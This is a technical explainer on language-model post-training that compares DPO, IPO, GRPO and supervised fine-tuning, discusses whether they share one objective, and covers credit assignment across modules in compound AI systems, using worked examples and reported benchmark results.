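Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues pointed out that this happens whatever the value of $\beta$. For a 100% win rate, the reward for $y$ must be infinitely higher than the reward for $y'$, and no finite KL penalty can balance an infinite difference. The KL penalty in the original derivation therefore has no effect on the policy that training eventually approaches. The shrinking weight slows the growth of the margin but never reverses it.

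Small samples make the problem common. If $y$'s true win rate is 80% and the data contain three comparisons, there is a 51% chance that $y$ wins all three. With one comparison per pair, which is typical of preference data, the winner has always won every comparison. The same is true of pairs made from recorded scores, even when the scores differ by only 0.02.

A separate reward model gives some protection because in practice it does not fit the data perfectly, so its rewards stay finite and the KL penalty can counteract them. DPO skips the reward model and loses this protection. Developers can limit the margin by stopping training early, but then the length of training determines the limit instead of $\beta$.

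Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' own repair is identity preference optimisation (IPO). They start from a general objective,

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\big[\Psi(P(y \succ y'))\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

in which $y$ comes from the policy, $y'$ comes from a fixed comparison policy, and $\Psi$ is any function that does not decrease. If choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, DPO corresponds to the log-odds, $\Psi(q) = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$. An improvement in the win rate from 50% to 60% is then worth 0.41, and one from 99% to 99.9% is worth 2.31. IPO uses the win rate itself, $\Psi(q) = q$, which makes the same improvements worth 0.1 and 0.009. The win rate cannot exceed 1, so the penalty always has something finite to balance.

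The resulting loss gives every pair the same target margin:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(m_\theta - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^{2}\right].$$

With $\beta = 0.1$ the target is 5. Training widens the margin if it is below the target and narrows it if it is above. If two outputs each have a reference probability of 0.5 and one always wins, the winner's probability under IPO settles at 0.62 for $\beta = 1$ and at 0.993 for $\beta = 0.1$. Under DPO it approaches 1 in both cases.

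IPO gives score gaps of 0.02 and 0.8 the same target, so it does not restore the information about the gap's size. It also does not prevent displacement. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that the loss controls the ratio between the two outputs but not how far each has moved from the reference model. If the log-ratios are −20 and −25, the margin matches its target of 5 and the loss is zero, although the preferred output is almost 500 million times less likely than under the reference model. Razin and colleagues found displacement in their experiments with IPO too.

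The original evidence for IPO came from toy problems with at most four possible actions and no language model. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) later tested IPO on language models, training versions of Qwen 2.5 on school arithmetic problems from GSM8K. IPO scored higher than DPO with 1.5 billion parameters (52.2% against 49.1%) but lower with 7 billion (81.4% against 83.9%), so these results give no general reason to choose IPO.

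Li also compared plain DPO with 19 alternatives on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, with five runs per method. The alternatives included IPO, a version with calibrated rewards, and losses that add a supervised term. None was significantly better than DPO after a correction for the number of comparisons. The best, ORPO, which builds the supervised loss into the preference loss, scored 53.9% against DPO's 49.8%. With so few runs and a strict threshold, the test could miss a gain of this size, so the result does not rule out that the alternatives help.

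The one significant difference was a loss. SimPO drops the reference model, averages log-probabilities over tokens and adds a fixed target $\gamma$ for the gap:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right).$$

It scored 11.5 points below DPO on the small model, but on the 7-billion-parameter model it scored 85.8%, the highest of the five supervised and preference losses that Li tested at that size. This was partly because the strict marking program accepted the format of its answers more often.

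## Whether the three losses are one objective in different forms

On the mountain question, DPO and GRPO make their first update in the same direction, although DPO compares pairs of runs and GRPO compares each run with the group's average. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 argue that this happens because supervised, reinforcement-learning and direct-preference losses are forms of a single objective. If these papers are right, developers can choose a loss by cost and convenience alone.

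### One form for all three gradients

For a single input, each loss moves the model's weights in the direction

$$\sum_i w_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x),$$

where $y_i$ is run $i$ and the number $w_i$ is the run's weight. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *LaViDa-R1*, train a model of text and images with this formula, and they credit *DeepSeekMath* with first pointing it out. The weights below leave out clipping, the KL penalty and the division by length.

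| Loss | Weight of a run | Source of the runs | Do failed runs count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered fine-tuning | 1 for a pass, 0 for a fail | The current model or an earlier one | No |
| REINFORCE with a baseline | Score minus baseline | The current model | Yes, if the baseline is above zero |
| GRPO | Score minus group mean, divided by the standard deviation | The current model or a very recent one | Yes, if another run in the group passes |
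| DPO on all pairs | $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$ for each pair where it is the better run, minus the same for each pair where it is the worse | Usually a fixed collection | Yes, if a better run exists for the same input |

Because the weights all multiply the same quantity, developers can mix losses by averaging the weights. Li, Zhu and colleagues average the GRPO advantage with a weight of 1 for the best run in the group and 0 for the rest. On the mountain question, that would give run A a weight of 1.37 and each failed run a weight of −0.29.

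Lv, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training*, split the gradient into four factors:

$$\mathbb{1}_{\text{stable}} \cdot \frac{1}{\pi_{\text{div}}} \cdot \hat{A} \cdot \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta.$$

The first factor is 0 where clipping switches off the update and 1 elsewhere. $\hat{A}$ is the advantage, and the last factor is the gradient of the probability itself. The divisor $\pi_{\text{div}}$ varies between methods. The supervised loss has an advantage of 1 and divides by the current probability, which gives the gradient of the logarithm. PPO and GRPO divide by the probability under the model that generated the run. Some methods train on solutions from another source, for which that probability is unknown, and set the divisor to 1. With a divisor of 1, a token with a current probability of 0.01 gets a hundredth of the weight it has in the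 supervised loss.

Yan, Schwing and Wang extended Lv and colleagues' framework to DPO, which the original table of methods omits. They used pairs in which a worked solution is preferred to the model's own newly sampled output. The DPO gradient then splits into a supervised term for the solution and a REINFORCE term with a negative score for the model's output. The coefficients of the two terms have the same size, $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$.

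The three losses share a form, but this is weak evidence that they share an objective, because almost any rule that makes some texts more likely and others less likely fits that form. The test is whether they lead to the same model despite their different weights and sources of runs.

### GRPO and DPO before and after the first update

Before the first update, DPO gives every pair a weight of $\beta/2$, so run A's total weight on the mountain question is $3\beta/2$ and each failed run's is $-\beta/2$. The GRPO advantages have the same ratio of 3 to −1, so the updates differ only in size, and changing the step size removes that difference. If $k$ of $G$ runs pass, the ratio of a passing run's weight to a failed run's is $G-k$ to $-k$ under both losses.

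By Bay and Yearick's formula, when runs are scored pass or fail, GRPO's update is the difference between the average gradient of the passing runs and that of the failing runs, multiplied by a factor. In *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning*, Truong, Pandey and colleagues (2026) prove that DPO's gradient combines the same kind of difference, taken for each pair of a passing and a failing run, with a separate positive weight for each pair.

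Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested a consequence of this view in *It Takes Two: Your GRPO Is Secretly DPO*. If GRPO works by contrasting passing runs with failing ones, a group of two should be enough. The advantages in such a group are +1 and −1 if the results differ and both 0 if they agree. The researchers trained three models with groups of two and of 16 and tested them on five sets of mathematics problems. Groups of two kept 98.1% of the average performance of groups of 16, with an eighth of the runs and about a fifth of the training time.

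Groups of two did much worse than groups of 16 in one case. A 1.5-billion-parameter model's chance of solving a problem from the 2025 AIME competition at least once in 32 attempts was 46.8% with groups of two and 56.4% with groups of 16. Overall, the experiment is good evidence that GRPO does not need large groups. But both versions sampled fresh runs throughout training, so the experiment does not show that a fixed set of pairs would work as well.

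After the first update, DPO's weights shrink as the margins grow. In the earlier example with $\beta = 1$, training lowers run A's total weight from 1.5 to 0.62, and the failed runs no longer have equal weights.

GRPO instead discards the four runs and samples four more. The system is now better at the question, so suppose three of the new runs pass. Each passing run has an advantage of 0.58 and the failed run has −1.73, so the largest weight goes to a mistake the model still makes. DPO's pairs are fixed, so they contain only the mistakes of the model that generated them.

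*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) concludes that DPO replaces the whole problem rather than refining the estimate of the policy gradient, because its training samples no runs. In practice the boundary is less sharp, since developers can use DPO on fresh pairs and often use GRPO on slightly old runs. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* treats old runs as the general case for GRPO's family of methods. It recommends limiting how far each update moves the policy and choosing deliberately which runs to train on.

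### The argument that the choice is only one of engineering

The strong version of the claim covers the whole of training and has three premises:

1. Filtered fine-tuning is a policy gradient with weights of 0 and 1.
2. DPO and KL-penalised reinforcement learning have the same best policy.
3. Losses with the same best policy produce the same trained model.

Lv and colleagues argue that supervised and reinforcement learning optimise a common objective without intrinsic conflict. Jiang and colleagues likewise conclude that training with both "ultimately collapses to the RL objective". Truong and colleagues describe DPO as a way to follow GRPO's direction that takes less compute. These claims rest on premises that are true under certain conditions, which real training often fails to meet.

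### Filtered fine-tuning is a policy gradient on fresh runs

With pass-or-fail scores and runs from the current model, the first premise is exactly true, since REINFORCE without a baseline has the same weights. Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *S-GRPO*, reach the supervised loss from GRPO's side. They take a group of one, make its only member a known correct answer with an advantage of 1, and drop the KL penalty. What remains is the ratio of the answer's new probability to its old one. Close to the old model, this is approximately

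$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)} \approx 1 + \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x),$$

and only the middle term depends on the weights being trained. The approximation gets worse as the model moves away from the old one.

The match also depends on who wrote the text. *GFT* (2026) points out that ordinary supervised training averages over an expert's texts, not the model's own. Jiang and colleagues make the two averages agree mathematically by giving the expert's text a score of $1/\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ and every other text a score of 0. An expert answer that the model would write 1% of the time then scores 100, and one that it would write half the time scores 2. No evaluator gives such scores, and they change whenever the model does. The algebra is correct, but imitating an expert is still a different task from raising a fixed score.

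Runs from an older version of the system fall between these cases. The supervised loss then maximises a lower bound on the expected score. The proof in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* also assumes that the older model could have written anything the current one writes. Language models give almost every text some probability, so this assumption usually holds in theory. But a real pool of runs contains only a few of the possible texts, and the loss has no examples of the others.

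Old runs harm filtered fine-tuning less than they harm losses with negative weights. Le Roux and colleagues note that removing failed runs gives the objective an upper bound, because a log-probability cannot exceed zero. Losses with negative weights need some other limit, such as GRPO's clipping or DPO's shrinking weights.

Lv and colleagues' common objective makes room for both kinds of data:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[s(y)] - \mu\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{demo}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta),$$

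where $\pi_{\text{demo}}$ is the distribution of the demonstrations. Its gradient is the policy gradient plus $\mu$ times the supervised gradient. This shows that developers can add the two losses together, but not that one can replace the other. If a tenth of the demonstrations are wrong, a model that copies them perfectly has an average score of 0.9, while the first term alone favours a model that scores 1. Filtering out the wrong demonstrations removes this conflict.

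### DPO and reinforcement learning share an optimum if the choices are uncertain

Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from the KL-penalised objective, so both have the same best policy under certain conditions. One condition is that the model can represent that policy. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) states that the formula for the best policy comes from optimising over every possible policy. A network of limited size can represent only some of them.

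Another condition is that judges' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) studies general preferences, which need not follow that model, and finds that DPO's best policy then usually has no explicit formula and depends on how developers sample the pairs. Suppose judges prefer answer 1 to answer 2 and answer 2 to answer 3, each 90% of the time, but split evenly between answers 1 and 3. No set of Bradley–Terry scores fits all three results. Let $\beta$ be 1 and let the reference model give the three answers equal probabilities. DPO then gives answer 3 a probability of about 1% if nearly all the pairs compare 1 with 2 and 2 with 3, but about 47% if nearly all compare 1 with 2 and 1 with 3.

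Pairs made from recorded scores fail the Bradley–Terry condition in a simpler way, because the run with the higher score always wins. Under the KL-penalised objective, a fresh run's weight is $s - \beta\,\ell_\theta(y)$ minus a baseline, where $s$ is the run's score and $\ell_\theta(y)$ is its log-ratio to the reference model. Training settles when $s - \beta\,\ell_\theta(y)$ is the same for every run. If a pass scores 1, a fail scores 0 and $\beta = 0.1$, their log-ratios then differ by 10. DPO has no such stopping point when the passing run always wins.

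To restore the shared optimum, developers would have to mark the failed run as the better one in 27% of comparisons, which is the rate the Bradley–Terry model gives for scores of 1 and 0. With those labels, DPO's best margin is also 10. The second premise is therefore false for the pairs that developers would normally make for a system with a checking program.

The remaining condition is coverage, meaning that the pairs include all the outputs that matter. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that DPO and reinforcement learning can give the same result without it, however few pairs there are. This holds if the reinforcement learning uses a reward model trained on the same pairs, the reward model and the policy can express the same set of scores, optimisation is exact, and the policy can represent the solution. Coverage matters when reinforcement learning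 uses the evaluator itself. If the model starts to write a query unlike any in the pairs, DPO has no direct evidence about it, while in reinforcement learning the evaluator scores its result.

### Why the same optimum can lead to different models

The third premise requires unlimited data, perfect optimisation and a unique best policy. Without a KL penalty, a model that always writes the same correct solution and one that varies among ten correct solutions both get the highest possible score. Which one training produces depends on the loss, the starting model and the number of steps.

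Swamy and colleagues tested the premise by training Pythia language models to summarise forum posts, a task close to the conditions of their theorem. In the offline version, DPO trained on pairs that people had ranked. In the online version, a reward model learned from the same pairs, starting from the same model. The policy then wrote 25 summaries of each post, and DPO trained on the ones that the reward model ranked highest and lowest. Both versions used the same loss and settings. GPT-4o, as judge, preferred the online version's summaries more often, by a roughly constant 10 to 12 percentage points as the researchers varied the amount of data.

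This result is puzzling because the online version uses no extra human judgements: its new labels all come from a reward model trained on the old ones. Swamy and colleagues argue that the online version does better because judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A simple reward model can be learned from limited data, and reinforcement learning then only has to search the policies that do well under some simple reward model. Offline DPO searches all policies, so it needs more data to find a good one.

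Several results fit this explanation. A reward model much smaller than the policy was about as good at picking the best of many summaries as one the policy's size. When the task was to write a two-word summary, which is hardly harder than judging one, the online version's advantage shrank to about one point. The advantage disappeared when the score was ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a human-written summary. A model that could predict this score could, in effect, already write the human summary. Nearly tripling the number of posts used in online training barely helped, which counts against the idea that extra samples make the optimisation easier. Swamy and colleagues present their explanation as the one with the least evidence against it, not as proven.

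Both versions used the DPO loss, so the gain came from adding a reward model and fresh samples rather than from changing the formula. This supports part of the engineering view. But the experiment also shows that the source of the runs can change the result, even where the theory predicts no difference. The case for fresh runs is stronger with a checking program, because every new run gets a real score that the old data did not contain.

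Swamy and colleagues expect a larger gap on tasks that require longer planning, which would include those of many compound systems. Fresh runs may not be enough to close it. Truong and colleagues built their DPO pairs from fresh runs of a four-module system, and plain DPO still scored 8 to 16 points below GRPO on four tests. But they used only the best and worst of every four runs, so DPO also trained on less of the data.

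### Three hard cases

Three unusual sets of scores show where the weights agree and differ. The DPO weights below are for all pairs before the first update, in units of $\beta/2$.

| Scores on one input | Filtered fine-tuning | GRPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every run fails | 0 | 0 | No pairs |
| 0.90 and 0.88 | Depends on the threshold | +1 and −1 | +1 and −1 |
| 99 of 100 runs pass | 1 per pass, 0 for the fail | +0.10 per pass, −9.95 for the fail | +1 per pass, −99 for the fail |

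When every run fails, a model can't learn from those runs alone under any of the three losses, so the usual remedies add a correct example from elsewhere. In *S-GRPO*, Yan, Tang and colleagues replace the least probable run in the failed group with a known correct answer and give it a score of 1. In a group of four, the advantages become 1.73 for the correct answer and −0.58 for each failed run, as on the mountain question. Lv and colleagues switch to the supervised loss on a worked solution when too few runs pass. With a 7-billion-parameter model, this beat the strongest method they compared it with by 7 points on the 2024 AIME competition, or about two of its 30 problems. Yan, Schwing and Wang use DPO to train the model to prefer a worked solution to its own attempt, and they need only 128 such solutions.

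*LaViDa-R1* uses a diffusion language model, which can fill in the parts of a text in any order. When every run fails, Li, Zhu and colleagues place the correct answer at the end and have the model fill in the reasoning before it.

These remedies are harder to apply to a compound system. The correct answer to the mountain question, "yes", does not contain a search query, so developers would need a complete run, which they could get from an expert or by repairing a failed run, as in SiriuS.

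A small extra term in the score can create a training signal where there should be none. Truong and colleagues subtract up to 0.05 from a run's score for tool calls and up to 0.05 for steps. If all four runs fail, the one with the fewest calls and steps generally scores highest, so the resulting pair trains the system to fail sooner.

Suppose two runs score 0.90 and 0.88. Filtered fine-tuning keeps both if the threshold is 0.85, one if it is 0.89 and neither if it is 0.95. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which is only 0.01, so the advantages are +1 and −1, the same as for a pass and a fail. Dr. GRPO leaves out the division and gives +0.01 and −0.01. Under the KL-penalised objective with $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy would raise the better run's probability relative to the other's by only 22%, whereas DPO would keep raising it.

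Adding a third run with a score of 0.10 breaks the match between GRPO and DPO. The GRPO advantages are 0.73, 0.68 and −1.41, so training raises both good runs by similar amounts. The DPO weights are 2, 0 and −2. The run that scored 0.88 gets 0 because it is the better run in one pair and the worse run in the other. The equivalence at the start of training therefore depends on pass-or-fail scores, the only kind that Wu and colleagues analyse. *S-GRPO* uses a threshold to convert graded scores to pass or fail. This restores the match, but the gap of 0.02 between the two good runs becomes either 0 or 1, depending on the threshold.

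Suppose a system succeeds on 99 of 100 runs of the same input. Filtered fine-tuning trains on the 99 successes, which show something the system can already do, and leaves out the one failure. GRPO and DPO both give the failure 99 times the weight of each success, with the opposite sign.

How much the input counts overall depends on the method. GRPO's multiplier is 0.10 for this input and 0.5 for one that half the runs pass. All-pairs DPO gets 99 pairs from this input and 2,500 from the evenly split one. With one pair per input, DPO gives the two inputs equal weight at the start of training. GRPO also rarely samples the mistake. In 92% of groups of eight, every run would pass and the advantages would all be zero. DPO can reuse the failed run in every epoch, even after the model has stopped making that mistake.

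## Dividing one score among several modules

In run B on the mountain question, the query was good but the answer was wrong, and GRPO gives both texts the same advantage of −0.58. Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each module contributed to a score.

Some methods give every module the system's score unchanged. Others estimate each module's contribution by rerunning parts of the system or training an extra model. SysDPO applies one preference loss to whole runs of the system, and that loss determines how much each module changes.

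### Copying the score to every module

SiriuS gives every role in a passing run full credit, and the simplest reinforcement-learning methods also copy the score. This is correct on average. A run's log-probability is a sum with one term for each module's text, so the policy gradient for the weights $\theta_i$ of module $i$ is

$$\nabla_{\theta_i} J = \mathbb{E}\big[s\,\nabla_{\theta_i} \log \pi_{\theta_i}(y_i \mid x_i)\big],$$

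where $s$ is the score of the whole run. If the module runs several times, the formula has one such term for each call.

Suppose half the queries are good, and the system passes half the time after a good query and never after a bad one. The average score is 0.25. With this as the baseline, a good query gets a weight of 0.75 when the run passes and −0.25 when it fails, which averages to 0.25. A bad query always gets −0.25. Over many runs, training therefore favours good queries, even though it makes half of the good queries it samples less likely.

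The difficulty is that the weights are noisy. In this example, a good query's weight has an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so it takes 16 runs to bring the standard error down to half the average. Run B's query becomes more likely only because run A used the same one, and a different wording in run B would have received only the penalty. Each additional module that can spoil a run adds more of this noise.

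### Multi-module GRPO

GRPO compares several outputs written for the same prompt. In a compound system, only the first module is sure to see the same input in every run. The answering module gets whatever passages the search returned, and some runs call a module more often than others. Ziems and colleagues adapt GRPO to such systems in four steps:

1. Run the system several times on one input and score each run.
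2. Split each run into its module calls and attach the run's score to every call.
3. Put all the first calls of a module into one group, all its second calls into another, and so on.
4. Compute GRPO's advantages within each group, and divide each text's loss by its own length.

On the mountain question, this gives two groups, one of four queries and one of four answers. Both groups have the scores 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the advantages are again 1.73 and −0.58, and the good query in run B still gets −0.58. The only difference from treating each run as a single text is the division by length.

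The prompts in a group can differ. In the answering module's group, runs A and B have useful passages while runs C and D do not. The average score is 0.5 after the useful passages and 0 after the others. If each answer were measured against the average for its kind of passages, run A would get +0.5, run B would get −0.5, and runs C and D would get 0. Using the group average instead penalises the module in runs C and D for failing with passages that could not have helped it. This adds noise but does not push the module in a wrong direction on average, because it receives its passages before it writes anything.

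Groups can also lack calls from some runs. If one run searches three times and the others twice, the group of third searches has only one member. The method can either discard such groups or fill each gap by repeating a randomly chosen call of the same module from the shorter run, together with that run's score. Ziems and colleagues filled the gaps, so some calls from short runs counted more than once. A final step selects group members so that their scores vary as much as possible, which makes groups with equal scores less common.

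Ziems and colleagues tested the method on three tasks with two 8-billion-parameter models. In Banking77, the system classifies a bank customer's message, which needs only one module, so the method reduces to ordinary GRPO. PAPILLON has two modules. One rewrites a private request without personal details, so that the system can send it to a stronger outside model, and the other uses the reply to write an answer. For HoVer, a query-writer and a note-taker alternate over four rounds of searching for the Wikipedia articles needed to check a claim. All the modules shared one adapter, and each training run sampled the system 36,000 times.

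| Task | Model | Untrained | Prompts only | Multi-module GRPO | Prompts, then GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking77 | Llama 3.1 | 58.4 | 59.4 | 63.7 | 63.7 |
| Banking77 | Qwen3 | 64.6 | 65.9 | 64.9 | 69.1 |
| PAPILLON | Llama 3.1 | 76.2 | 83.9 | 83.9 | 86.5 |
| PAPILLON | Qwen3 | 78.3 | 78.1 | 83.3 | 81.1 |
| HoVer | Llama 3.1 | 59.5 | 63.4 | 60.2 | 68.3 |
| HoVer | Qwen3 | 60.6 | 69.3 | 71.0 | 71.5 |
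| Average | | 66.3 | 70.0 | 71.2 | 73.4 |

On the two tasks with several modules, GRPO raised the score by about 6 points on average, with gains ranging from 0.7 to 10.4 points. Copying the score to each module can therefore train a system of several modules, at least when the system has two modules and four rounds of search.

The trained modules also changed in ways that suited the rest of the system. For one HoVer claim, the untrained query-writer wrote a full-sentence question that found none of the three relevant articles. After training, it wrote a list of names and keywords that found all three. The note-taker sometimes began to record which facts the search had not yet confirmed, so the next query could look for them. Ziems and colleagues picked these examples by hand from cases that improved, so the examples do not show how common such changes were.

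The experiments give no reason to prefer grouping module calls over grouping whole runs. A version that keeps each run whole and divides by its total length scored 75.3 on HoVer with Qwen3, compared with 71.0 in the table. That version also used a different policy-gradient loss and more tuning, so the gain may not come from the grouping.

### Better prompts before training

The last column of the table uses BetterTogether, which first improves the prompts and then trains the weights with the new prompts fixed. Soylu, Potts and Khattab introduced it in 2024 with filtered fine-tuning, and Ziems and colleagues extended it to reinforcement learning. Ziems and colleagues improved the prompts with MIPROv2, which proposes instructions and worked examples for each module and searches for the combination with the highest system score.

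Prompt optimisation and weight training seem to help in different ways. Combining prompt optimisation with GRPO was the best method in four of the six cases and tied for best in one. On PAPILLON with Qwen3, GRPO alone was better. The reported 11% improvement over the untrained system is relative and equals 7.1 points. On average, the combination beat prompt optimisation alone by 3.4 points and GRPO alone by 2.2. These averages are more reliable than the single comparisons, because each case was repeated three times and standard deviations reached 5.6 points on PAPILLON.

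The order of prompt improvement and GRPO may matter. On HoVer with Llama, GRPO added only 0.7 points when it started from the original prompts, but 4.9 when it started from the improved ones. Ziems and colleagues suggest that a weak system rarely produces high-scoring runs, so GRPO has little to learn from until better prompts raise the success rate.

Prompt optimisation also took an average of only 1.4 hours on one GPU, while GRPO took 18.7 hours on two, or about 27 times as much GPU time. Prompt optimisation alone gave three quarters of GRPO's average gain.

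### A separate baseline for each module

*Dr. MAS* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows that using GRPO's group mean and standard deviation for every module can give some modules very large updates when the modules run at different rates.

Suppose a system searches only when it needs evidence, and seven of its eight runs on a question pass. The failed run calls the search module six times, one passing run calls it once, and the other six do not search at all. GRPO's advantages are −2.65 for the failed run and +0.38 for each passing run, so six of the search module's seven calls get −2.65. GRPO's rescaling always makes the average squared advantage across the runs 1, but the average across the search module's calls is 6.0.

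Feng and colleagues give a general formula for this inflation. For module $k$, the average squared size of the gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|g_k\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\|z_k\|^2 \cdot \frac{\sigma_k^2 + (\mu_k - \mu)^2}{\sigma^2} + \Delta_k.$$

The symbols are:

- $g_k$ is the gradient from one call of the module, and $z_k$ is the same gradient before multiplication by the advantage.
- $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores over all runs in the group.
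- $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the same quantities over the module's calls, so a run counts once for each call.
- $\Delta_k$ is a correction for any correlation between the squared advantage and the squared size of $z_k$, which Feng and colleagues argue is usually small.

The fraction is the average squared advantage over the module's calls. In the example, $\mu = 0.875$, $\sigma^2 = 0.109$, $\mu_k = 0.143$ and $\sigma_k^2 = 0.122$, so the fraction is 6.0. It grows when a module's calls come mainly from runs whose scores are far from the mean. The mountain system does not have this problem because it calls every module exactly once per run, which makes the fraction 1.

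The remedy is to use each module's own mean and standard deviation:

$$A_{i,k} = \frac{s_i - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}.$$

The search module's six calls in the failed run now get an advantage of −0.41 each, and its one call in the passing run gets +2.45. These advantages add up to zero, whereas the earlier ones lowered the probability of almost everything the module had written. The fraction in the formula becomes 1.

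The new baseline has a small theoretical drawback. A module that decides whether to continue a loop affects how often it runs, and therefore affects $\mu_k$. A baseline that depends on the module's output can change the average gradient.

Feng and colleagues compared the two baselines on a mathematics system with a solver and a verifier, and on a search system with three modules. The modules either shared one set of weights or had separate ones. The figures are average accuracies over six mathematics tests or seven question-answering tests, with 16 attempts per question.

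| Task | Model | Weights | GRPO | Own baseline per module |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen3-4B | Shared | 56.8 | 59.0 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3-4B | Separate | 57.5 | 61.1 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3-8B | Shared | 57.8 | 62.3 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3-8B | Separate | 58.1 | 60.7 |
| Search | Qwen2.5-3B | Shared | 34.8 | 36.7 |
| Search | Qwen2.5-3B | Separate | 34.5 | 36.9 |
| Search | Qwen2.5-7B | Shared | 41.5 | 42.5 |
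| Search | Qwen2.5-7B | Separate | 28.0 | 43.8 |

The mathematics gains average 3.2 points and appear in all four settings. The two-module system outperformed a single model trained by GRPO by 1 to 2 points with the shared baseline and by 3 to 6 points with separate baselines.

The headline 15.2% relative gain on search is less representative. About three quarters of it comes from the last row, where the system trained with ordinary GRPO stopped searching. In the other three search settings, the gain averages just under 2 points. The method therefore looks valuable for protecting against collapse and modestly helpful otherwise.

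Feng and colleagues tested the two parts of the correction in the setting that had collapsed, and either part alone prevented most of the damage. Accuracy rose from 28.0% to 39.1% with each module's own mean, to 42.9% with its own standard deviation, and to 43.8% with both.

Giving a module its own baseline corrects the size of its updates, but those updates still use a copy of the system's score. Feng and colleagues list credit assignment across modules as an unsolved problem.

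### Running the rest of the system again

Developers can estimate a query's value by keeping it fixed, running the rest of the system several times and averaging the scores. Runs A and B both used the good query. One passed and one failed, so its estimated value is 0.5. The queries in runs C and D have an estimated value of 0, though each estimate is based on a single answer.

These values split each run's advantage between the two modules. The query's share is its value minus the average score of 0.25. The answer's share is the final score minus the query's value.

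| Run | Score minus mean | Query's share | Answer's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.75 | +0.25 | +0.50 |
| B | −0.25 | +0.25 | −0.50 |
| C | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| D | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |

The good query in run B now gets positive credit, and the wrong answer gets the whole penalty. The answers in runs C and D get no penalty, because the bad queries already account for the failure.

Motwani and colleagues build on this idea in MALT, a method for a system of three modules. A generator answers a question, a verifier criticises the answer, and a refiner writes the final version. For each training question, the generator writes three answers, the verifier writes three critiques of each answer, and the refiner writes three final versions for each critique. The resulting tree contains 27 complete runs and takes 39 module calls, whereas 27 separate runs would take 81.

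A checking program scores each final version 0 or 1. The value of a critique is the average over its three final versions, and the value of a first answer is the average over its three critiques:

$$V(\text{critique}) = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{l=1}^{3} s_l, \qquad V(\text{answer}) = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{k=1}^{3} V(\text{critique}_k).$$

The researchers label texts with a value above 0.5 "correct" and all others "incorrect". They train a separate copy of the model for each of the three roles, using the supervised loss on the correct texts. They then train the verifier and refiner with DPO on pairs of one correct and one incorrect text that had the same input. DPO did not help the generator. On MATH, it reduced the accuracy of a Llama-3.1-8B generator from 52.25% to 51.25%, perhaps because the model's developers had already used DPO on similar answers.

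The tree grows quickly with the number of modules. With three branches at each of five modules, each question would need 243 final outputs. The values also describe the system before training. Training then changes all three copies, so a critique that the original refiner could not use may become useful once the refiner improves.

### What the cut at 0.5 discards

With two answers per query, the good query on the mountain question has a value of exactly 0.5. MALT's rule requires a value above 0.5, so the query gets the label "incorrect", the same as the two bad queries. The query-writer then has no correct example to imitate and no pair for DPO, even though the good query has a higher value than the bad queries, which have a value of 0.

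MALT uses three branches, so no estimate can equal 0.5. A query with a true value of 0.5 gets either label with equal probability. Labels are also noisy when the true value is above 0.5. If a critique leads to a right answer 60% of the time, there is a 35% chance that at most one of its three final versions is right, in which case the critique gets the wrong label.

The cut at 0.5 affects difficult questions most. If no first answer leads to success more than half the time, the generator gets no example from that question. Two critiques also fail to form a pair if their values are on the same side of the cut, such as 1/3 and 0 or 1 and 2/3. Motwani and colleagues describe 0.5 as a compromise between keeping more examples and excluding weaker ones, and they suggest raising it towards 1 over repeated rounds. For the mountain question, where the best query has a value of 0.5, a better rule would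 compare the queries with one another.

### MALT compared with supervised training alone

Motwani and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on questions from GSM8K, MATH and CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge. The most informative comparison is with a system whose three modules were trained only on the correct texts, without DPO. The "vote" rows show results for the most common answer from three runs of the system.

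| System of three modules | GSM8K | CommonsenseQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, one run | 84.75 | 77.50 | 51.75 |
| Supervised only, one run | 80.00 | 75.50 | 52.50 |
| MALT, one run | 83.50 | 77.50 | 52.25 |
| Untrained, vote | 87.00 | 79.00 | 53.50 |
| Supervised only, vote | 86.75 | 76.00 | 53.75 |
| MALT, vote | 90.50 | 81.50 | 57.25 |

With voting, MALT scores 3.5 to 5.5 points higher than supervised training alone, so the pairs with incorrect texts appear to help. Supervised training by itself did little or made the system worse. The reported relative gains of 7% to 16% are over a weaker baseline, a single untrained model without voting.

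Without voting, MALT did about as well as the untrained system. Motwani and colleagues say that the trained system solves some new problems but occasionally hallucinates, and that voting removes many of these errors. But for Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a smaller model without instruction training, MALT raised accuracy on GSM8K in a single run from 60.5% to 71.0%, while supervised training alone raised it to 62.5%.

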